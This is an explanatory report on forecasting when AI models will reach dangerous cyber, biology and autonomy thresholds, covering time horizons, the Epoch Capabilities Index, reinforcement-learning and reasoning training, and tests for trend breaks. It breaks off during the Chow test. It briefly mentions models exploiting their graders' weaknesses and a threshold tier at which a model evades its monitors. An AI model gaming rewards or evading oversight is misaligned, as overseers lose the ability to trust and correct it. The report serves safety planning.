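# How changes in AI training break forecasts of dangerous capabilities

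## How dangerous capabilities are forecast from trends

AI developers and governments try to estimate when AI models will become able to help cause severe harm, for instance by breaking into well-defended computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. These estimates are usually trend forecasts, in which an analyst fits a curve to past test results and extends it to a future date. The method doesn't require a theory of why models improve, but it assumes that the causes of improvement will keep combining as they did in the past. That assumption may not hold, because developers changed how they train their leading models in 2024.

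### Capability thresholds

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer or government has said that it will require extra safeguards or other action. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, and most of their policies contain thresholds of this kind. (METR is a research organisation that tests frontier models, the most capable models of their time.)

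Companies tend to describe their thresholds in words rather than test scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or can automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model is High in biology if it can give someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. An example for autonomy is the second of three loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model at that tier, which OpenAI still treats as exploratory, roughly matches a human expert on long, complex work, such as a complete software project, and can reliably escape detection by those who monitor it.

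The date when a model crosses a capability threshold matters because safeguards take time to build. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level must have effective safeguards before release. At the next level, Critical, it must also have them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified them. A developer that learns from test results that a model has already crossed a threshold has to improvise safeguards or stop.

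In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after evaluations from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical cyber level. The company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls. It had more notice in biology, where it set out its preparations in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High level.

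Developers can get some warning of dangerous capabilities by testing their models often. Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations" frequent enough to raise an alert before a model reached a threshold. But developers can't test a model that does not exist yet, so they need a forecast to get a year or more of notice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

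### The time horizon

Forecasters need a measure that keeps rising for many years as models become more skilled. Single benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, work poorly because models often go from failing nearly all the questions to answering nearly all of them correctly within a year or two. METR instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes human experts.

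Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began by timing people. For most tasks longer than a minute, they hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The professionals worked in the same computing environment as the models and earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits data where some people take many times longer than the rest. The 170 tasks ranged from spotting the shell script in a list of four files (three seconds) to fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and rewriting a trading program to run much faster on a graphics processor (eight hours).

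Each model then attempts the tasks several times. It works inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, and a program marks the result as success or failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted for each model. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 0.8, which is h × e^(−1.39/β) with natural logarithms. In the data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds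 to a β of about 0.86.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and a model that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would. The horizon implies a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks, but not an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 when its estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

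The time horizon also compares AI systems with skilled people who are new to the project. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the time horizon is relevant to autonomous work and partly to hacking, but it does not directly measure skill in biology.

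Measurements are least reliable at the upper end of the scale. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, but it had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The revision changed some scores substantially. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model was the same. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

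### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on a wider range of tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, computes it as a single score for each model from results on many benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed for people. Two candidates who have sat different papers are hard to compare, because 70% on one paper may reflect more ability than 90% on the other. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together, from all the answers at once. In the form that appears in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the formula is:

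P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

The symbol θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function as before. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1, and an 88% chance if a is 2.

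The ECI applies this formula to whole benchmarks, because developers and testers often do not publish results question by question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put a model's average score on the left-hand side and gave each benchmark its own a and b. They searched for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model and a new one with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if models released between them took both the older and the newer tests.

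That scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same constant to every θ and every b leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore chose two fixed points, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

The two measures use the same curve, but the time horizon bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, while the ECI estimates it from the models' own results. The ECI's weakness for forecasting dangerous capabilities is that it measures general capability, whereas a threshold concerns one field. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored above the formula's prediction on a coding benchmark and below it on one that used images. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI and still be very good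 at its speciality. Epoch AI also computes separate versions for some fields, including a Cyber ECI.

### From a fitted line to a date

Time horizons have grown by multiplication, so a forecaster works with their logarithm, which turns steady multiplication into a straight line. The fit is an ordinary linear regression:

log h = c + s × (release date)

The constant c sets the height of the line, and s is its slope. The doubling time, meaning the time a horizon takes to double along the line, is log 2 divided by s.

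Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The horizon grew 3,300-fold, or about 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, which is one doubling every 6.3 months. Their full regression, which uses all the frontier models in between, gives a doubling time of 207 days, or 6.8 months.

To get a date, the forecaster must choose a level for the line to reach. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human work, 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. They thought a system with that horizon might be capable of catastrophic harm. The choice is a judgement, since the wording of a threshold like OpenAI's does not translate into a particular number of hours. Going from o3's horizon of 110 minutes to 167 hours is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per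 doubling, that takes about 1,350 days, which gives a date of December 2028. (The regression line itself reaches 167 hours later, in mid-2029, because o3 was above the line.) The date depends heavily on the slope, and a doubling time of four months would move it to June 2027.

Kwa and colleagues give an 80% interval about two years wide for their forecast date. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling the tasks, runs and models and adding noise to the human times. This interval reflects how precisely the past measurements determine the trend line. It doesn't account for future changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, and the researchers attribute most of their uncertainty to these two factors.

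### What the line stands in for

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use a model's release date to forecast its performance because the date summarises better algorithms and growing training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. They note that the date itself has no inherent effect on performance. It also reflects changes in data and in elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and token budgets. Elicitation alone can change a result substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, with a simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

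A trend forecast therefore rests on an assumption of stability: the line holds only while the mixture of training compute, data, methods and elicitation behind it keeps developing as before. Ho and colleagues provide the means to see what this involves. They treat a model's ability as the sum of two parts:

θ = k log F + q

F is training compute, k is the gain in ability from a given proportional increase in compute, and q is the quality of the algorithms. On the raw scale used here, which differs from the published ECI, frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone would have added an estimated 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), which leaves about 0.25 from more compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, the slope would fall to about 0.43. If a new training method instead doubled the contribution from algorithms, the slope would rise to about 0.85. In both cases,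 a forecaster who had only the earlier points would have extended the line at 0.55.

The assumption has some support. Developers changed a great deal between GPT-2 and o3, yet the logarithm of the time horizon stayed fairly close to a straight line. Many modest improvements arriving at a steady rate can produce a smooth trend. But a forecast could fail if a single change were large enough to shift that trend. Kwa and colleagues suggest, for example, that training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed it up, while limits on compute could slow it down.

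### Release date or training compute

Some forecasters predict test scores from training compute instead of the date. They fit scores against the logarithm of the number of operations used in training, then estimate how much compute will be used to train future models. They can update such a forecast when they learn something new about compute, its only explicit input, such as a delay in building data centres. But the forecast leaves out algorithmic progress unless they add a separate term for it. The version that Pimpale and colleagues tested also counts only the compute used in pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of data. It omits later training and inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model.

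A forecast based on release date, by contrast, reflects the past effect of all these inputs but measures none of them, so it cannot account for a change in any one of them.

Pimpale and colleagues compared training compute and release date as predictors on 38 models, fitting curves to earlier models and predicting later ones. When they predicted benchmark scores directly, the two did about equally well, with a typical error of 0.119 for compute and 0.125 for release date on a scale from 0 to 1. When they first predicted a general capability score and derived the benchmark result from that, release date had the lower error, at 0.082 against 0.105 for compute. These errors cover only frontier models, so the comparison rests on few data points and is noisy. Release date is the more practical choice in any case, because developers no longer disclose training compute for most frontier models.

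They therefore forecast from release date, and predicted that by January 2026 models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with strong elicitation. They said the forecast might be too conservative because it did not account for the recent growth in inference compute. Their compute-based method would not have fixed this, since it did not count inference compute either.

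## How reasoning, tool use and agentic training raised performance

Inference compute became a major source of progress in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. This was the first widely known reasoning model, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Over the next two years, developers extended the method from single answers to long tasks with tools. The new training raised test results quickly, partly because it drew on inputs and skills that earlier trends had hardly reflected.

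### From larger models to trained agents

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining. Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold, and much of its progress came from scaling up roughly the same method. The returns were fairly predictable. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Caputo describes the scaling laws researchers had found, under which a model's prediction error falls steadily as compute and data grow.

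By late 2024 the returns from larger pretraining runs seemed to be shrinking. Caputo cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large runs, although researchers disagreed about this. One possible cause was a shortage of text. Leading models seemed to train on about 15 trillion tokens, and one estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion.

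Developers had meanwhile found ways to get more from a pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's account of building a reasoning model, reviews them. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests with good answers. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers described in 2022, needs no further training. A user adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out intermediate steps and solves more hard problems.

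Scaffolds and tools came into wide use between 2022 and 2024. In a scaffold, the model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. A coding agent can repeat this cycle to open a file, change it, run the tests and respond to an error message. Better scaffolds could raise scores a lot without retraining, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified.

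Reasoning models are trained differently from earlier models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The newer model did far better on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, although OpenAI had not used much more compute to train it. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of progress in OpenAI's main models came from training done after the base model was built and from the longer reasoning this training made possible.

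The first reasoning models worked mostly on self-contained questions. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, could not use a search engine or a calculator. During 2025 and 2026, agentic training became a main focus for developers. This is reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools and sees their results.

### One training step

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model that had received no instruction tuning. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training in enough detail to follow a single step.

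The system picks 32 questions from fields such as mathematics and programming. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, which differ because it chooses its tokens partly at random. A program then checks every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earns a reward, and so does one that puts its reasoning and answer in the required format, but the reward doesn't depend on how the model reasoned.

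The system next compares each attempt with the other 15 at the same question:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward and A is its advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the group. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Two limits keep the new model close to the old one, so a single batch cannot change it too much. The cycle then repeats with new questions.

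If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. It can therefore learn only from questions it gets right on some attempts but not all.

Over 10,400 of these steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not shown it how. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

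Agentic training follows the same cycle, but each attempt covers a whole task. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model. The system picks a software problem and has the model attempt it several times. In each attempt, the model can edit files, run commands and search the web. The system then scores the results and updates the model. Long tasks can take hundreds of tool calls. When an attempt becomes too long for the model to read at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so the model also learns which information to keep.

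DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long. R1 was not much better at these tasks than DeepSeek's earlier model. Cursor later reduced the delay by having separate machines generate attempts and update the model at the same time.

Developers also needed many more tasks. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek assembled about 85,000, including 24,667 in software and 50,275 in web search. It took the software tasks from bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub for which a programmer had already written a fix. A task qualified only if that fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't cause any passing test to fail. DeepSeek also used AI agents to invent tasks that are "hard to solve but easy to verify". One of these is to plan a three-day trip that follows a complicated set of rules about hotels, ratings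 and budgets. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a short program can check it.

### Inference compute as a new input

Longer reasoning uses more compute each time someone runs the model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord separates the effect of longer reasoning from that of the training itself by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that was probably built from it. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better. But it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its gain came from the extra tokens. Similarly, OpenAI's charts for o1 show its AIME score rising from about 20% to about 80% when inference compute increased a hundredfold.

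A trend fitted to models from before 2024 includes little of the gain from longer reasoning, because those models had no good way to use so many tokens. The formula from Ho and colleagues has no term for inference compute, so this gain appears as a sudden improvement in the quality of the algorithms.

Inference compute also makes test results depend more heavily on the evaluator's token budget. A laboratory that allows a million tokens per task may report a much lower score for the same model than one that allows a hundred million. But more tokens do not always help. Ord notes that scores for some combinations of model and benchmark level off well before 80%.

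### Existing skill or new skill

Reinforcement learning may partly bring out skill that the pretrained model already had. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Over 100 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once (1 − 0.95^100). If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, its score on a single attempt improves greatly, although it could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

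Researchers measure the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning often raised pass@1 but left pass@k no higher than the base model's when k was large, and sometimes lowered it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a learning signal on the hardest problems, since the model gets no reward when every attempt fails.

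*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies in which base models could already backtrack and check their work, and training mainly taught them when to do so. In one study, starting the model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also concluded that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

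There is also evidence that training adds skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can get better at small sub-tasks it already solves sometimes, then combine those skills into solutions the base model never produced. While Cursor trained Composer 2, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose on problems held out from training. If training had only made the model more consistent, the best score should have stayed about level. This is one company's result on its own coding tasks, but those tasks are closer than mathematics questions to the ones used to measure the time horizon.

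Forecasters need to know whether training brings out skill a model already has or teaches it new skill. Existing skill is limited, so bringing it out should produce a level shift, meaning a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. This can happen with few resources and soon after someone finds the right method, which means that tests of the earlier model understated what it could become. New skill can keep accumulating as developers add tasks, and could sustain a faster rate of improvement.

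### Reliability over many steps

Small gains in reliability greatly improve performance on long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Raising p from 95% to 98% therefore raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 36% to 67%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. For a 50% success rate, the length is:

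H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

| Success per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps completed at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 27 |
| 98% | 67% | 34 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 138 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% would barely change its score on a benchmark of short questions, but it would double the length of task the model can complete. A time horizon can therefore keep doubling while scores on short tests seem to level off.

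The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, and it had to answer without reasoning first. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

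The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made later. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. So reasoning can extend the length of tasks a model can complete by more than the simple formula implies, because it both raises initial reliability and stops it from declining. When models had to do many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while R1 managed more than 100.

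Errors can spread, but an agent that runs its own tests can find and fix them, so one error need not ruin the task. Repairs also make steps hard to count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. Real runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet predict which.

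METR's data do not fit the formula either. If errors were independent, the 50% time horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8), but Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks showed. The formula explains why modest gains in reliability can multiply a time horizon, but it cannot predict the size of the increase.

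### Why the slope can change

Besides raising performance once, reinforcement learning could increase the later rate of improvement, because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning initially adds 1% to the compute used for pretraining. The table continues his arithmetic, with pretraining held constant.

| Reinforcement learning compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the last tenfold increase |
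|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

The first tenfold increase costs almost nothing extra, and the third multiplies the whole bill by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1 and released it about four months later. The tenfold figure almost certainly counts only the compute used for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase each year, whereas total training compute for frontier models was growing only about fourfold a year.

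The starting level of spending on reinforcement learning is uncertain because most developers do not publish it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, or roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. The share was below 1% for one Nvidia model and below 0.01% for one Microsoft model, but both had first been trained on reasoning generated by other companies' models. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

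Reinforcement learning compute cannot keep growing this fast. Suppose it starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows a thousandfold a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The two would be equal after about ten months, and reinforcement learning could then grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. Scores have tended to rise with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, so a thousandfold increase counts as three tenfold steps and a fourfold increase as only 0.6 of one. If growth slowed from a thousandfold to fourfold a year, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would therefore fall by about four-fifths, other things being equal. A trend line fitted only to the fast period would then overestimate progress, after lines fitted only to older data had underestimated it.

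### Evidence on whether the faster pace will ease

In May 2025, Epoch AI thought the growth of reinforcement learning compute could slow within about a year. Ord argued in November 2025 that this growth was close to its limit. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 that July suggested the company was already using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord estimated that the industry had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had slightly more room, perhaps for one or two more jumps.

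Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns for its compute. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord expects that once reinforcement learning becomes expensive, most further gains from this approach will come from longer reasoning, which users must pay for each time they use the model.

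Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely through longer outputs but doubts the estimate of poor returns. That estimate rests on slopes read from a few points on company charts, mostly for one mathematics competition. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved training recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as the method DeepSeek used. OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks.

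The cost of longer reasoning is falling too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. High costs are in any case a weaker barrier to dangerous uses than to ordinary ones, because an attacker may need only one success, while a company with millions of users pays for long reasoning millions of times.

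Developments since then give limited support to either side. In May 2026 Cursor released *Composer 2.5*, which started from the same pretrained model as Composer 2 and improved on it through more training, harder tasks and new learning methods. Further training was therefore still improving one company's coding model, but Cursor may have started with a smaller share of its training devoted to reinforcement learning than the largest developers had. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has solved its problems with pretraining, which would let pretraining contribute more to progress again. Astra's cyber results showed that frontier capabilities had not stalled by August 2026.

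The arithmetic about compute is hard to dispute, but it is much less certain that capabilities will slow along with compute. That depends on how much of the recent progress came from compute and how much from better tasks and methods. Epoch AI said in 2025 that better tasks and methods might explain most of it. Forecasters have good reason to give a slowdown substantial weight, but they cannot predict when it will happen from compute alone.

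### Where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that stays reliable over millions of attempts. A program can provide one with little computation by comparing each answer with the correct one. Developers usually need another model to grade an essay, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. DeepSeek had seen this happen, so it avoided model graders when it trained R1 to reason and used them only briefly for general requests.

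Gains should therefore be largest in fields with automatic checks, and early results fit this. OpenAI's o1 improved on GPT-4o most in those fields, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025). DeepSeek found the same difference within one model. A stage of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning raised an intermediate version of R1 from 59% to 74% on AIME, but only from 50% to 56% on a test of how much people would like its answers to general requests.

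Software is close to the ideal case because programmers have already written huge numbers of tests, and GitHub links many of them to real faults and their fixes. But the tests are better at checking whether code works than whether another programmer could maintain it, so scores may rise faster than usefulness in real projects.

Many parts of hacking are just as easy to check. A program can check whether an exploit crashed its target or retrieved a secret file that the developers planted, and a simulated network can record how far an attacker got. Finding flaws also depends on reading code, so cyber skills should benefit from training meant for software engineering. Staying hidden from alert human defenders, which matters for attacks on well-protected targets, is harder to check automatically.

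In biology, automatic checks cover less of what matters. A program can mark exam questions and some computer analyses, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did well on graduate-level biology problems. But OpenAI's High threshold concerns practical help to people with only basic training. Testing whether advice works in a laboratory takes people, materials and often days or weeks, so developers cannot repeat the test millions of times. Reinforcement learning should therefore raise scores on written biology tests sooner and more reliably than it improves the practical help a model can give.

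These differences between fields could shrink, because skills learned on checkable tasks sometimes carry over to others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports gains on tool-use tests whose environments and tools were not used in the model's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained the model on general tasks that no simple program could check, with rewards from a model that judged answers against written criteria. In 2025 Epoch AI considered it highly uncertain how well reasoning training would carry over to fields without clear answers. A forecaster who applies the pace of progress in software directly to biology assumes that the training carries over almost completely.

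## What counts as a break in a trend, and how soon one can be recognised

Reinforcement learning first shows up on a chart as a model scoring higher than the trend line predicted, whether it brings out existing skill or teaches new skill. The high score may signal a break, a lasting change in the process behind a trend that makes a curve fitted to earlier results mispredict later ones. It may also come from one exceptional model or a change in the test. Forecasters have to choose between these explanations with only a few results, and the choice can move a predicted date by years.

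### Four explanations for a high score

A break in a trend can be a level shift, in which results jump once and then rise at the old rate, or a slope change, in which the rate of improvement changes.

One unusual model is not a break, because later models return to the old line. The model may have happened to suit the tests, or its developer may have spent far more on it than usual.

An apparent break comes from the measurement. For example, METR's larger task suite raised GPT-5's time horizon by 0.63 of a doubling, equal to more than four months of progress on the old trend. An analyst who combined early models' scores on the old suite with later models' scores on the new one would find a false level shift of that size. Better elicitation has the same effect if evaluators use it only on new models. They can guard against this by retesting some old models under the new conditions. Epoch AI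 points out that more frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so it ran one version of its analysis on scores interpolated for every day.

If the test has stayed the same, later models' scores help to show whether a high score marks a lasting change. If they return to the old trend line, the high score was a one-off. If they stay above the line by a constant amount, there was a level shift, and if the gap keeps widening, the slope has changed.

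### How a break moves a predicted date

A single formula covers both kinds of break:

y = a + bt + δ·1[t ≥ τ] + γ·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and y is the score, on a scale that makes the old trend straight, such as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon. The constant a sets the height of the old line, and b is its slope. The break happens at date τ (tau). The term 1[t ≥ τ] equals 0 before τ and 1 from then on, so δ (delta) is the size of the one-off jump. The term max(0, t − τ) is 0 before τ and afterwards equals the time since τ, so γ (gamma) is the amount the break adds to the slope.

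Suppose that at the moment of the break a threshold lies a distance D above the old line. On the old line the wait would be D/b. After the break it is:

(D − δ) / (b + γ)

The table applies this to a time horizon that had been doubling every six months, so b is 2 doublings a year. The level shift adds 2 doublings at once. The slope change adds 2 doublings a year, which cuts the doubling time to three months.

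| Distance to the threshold | Old line | Level shift (δ = 2) | Slope change (γ = 2) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| 8 doublings | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 12 doublings | 6 years | 5 years | 3 years | 2.5 years |

The level shift brings the date forward by δ/b, which is one year here, however distant the threshold is. The slope change halves the wait, so its effect is larger for more distant thresholds. For the nearest threshold in the table, both changes give the same date, so a forecaster would not need to know which had happened.

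With only one result after the break, nobody can estimate δ and γ separately. Suppose a model appears four months after the break and scores 6 points above the old line. That score fits a jump of 6 points with no change in slope, an extra 18 points a year with no jump, or any combination of the two that adds up to 6 points at four months.

Economists faced this problem long before AI forecasters did. *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (Michael Clements and David Hendry, 1999) traces most serious failures of economic forecasts to unexpected shifts in the constants and trends of a series, which correspond to δ and γ here. Poor estimates of the old relationship matter much less. So neither a close fit to past data nor an error range calculated from past scatter gives much protection. After a shift, forecasts from the old line start to miss repeatedly in the same direction, whereas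 ordinary noise would put some results above the line and some below.

### Sudden break or smooth acceleration

The formula puts the whole change on one date, but progress may speed up gradually. With a dozen noisy scores, the two can look the same. For example, a score's rate of increase might climb steadily from 10 to 20 points a year over two years. A line that rises 12.5 points in the first year, then bends and rises 17.5 in the second, stays within 0.63 points of that curve, a gap smaller than the usual scatter of models around a trend.

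The two forecasts diverge after the last data point. If a threshold lies 50 points above the last score, the curve, which keeps getting steeper, reaches it in two years, while the broken line takes almost three. The past results provide almost no evidence about which forecast is right.

A forecaster can be fairly sure that progress has sped up without knowing whether it is still speeding up. Epoch AI had this problem when it compared eight curves on four measures of capability, including the ECI and the time horizon. Some of the curves had a break, while others accelerated smoothly, including a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the measures. But on each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

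### Testing for a break

The oldest standard test comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who set it out in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960). The analyst names a date, fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

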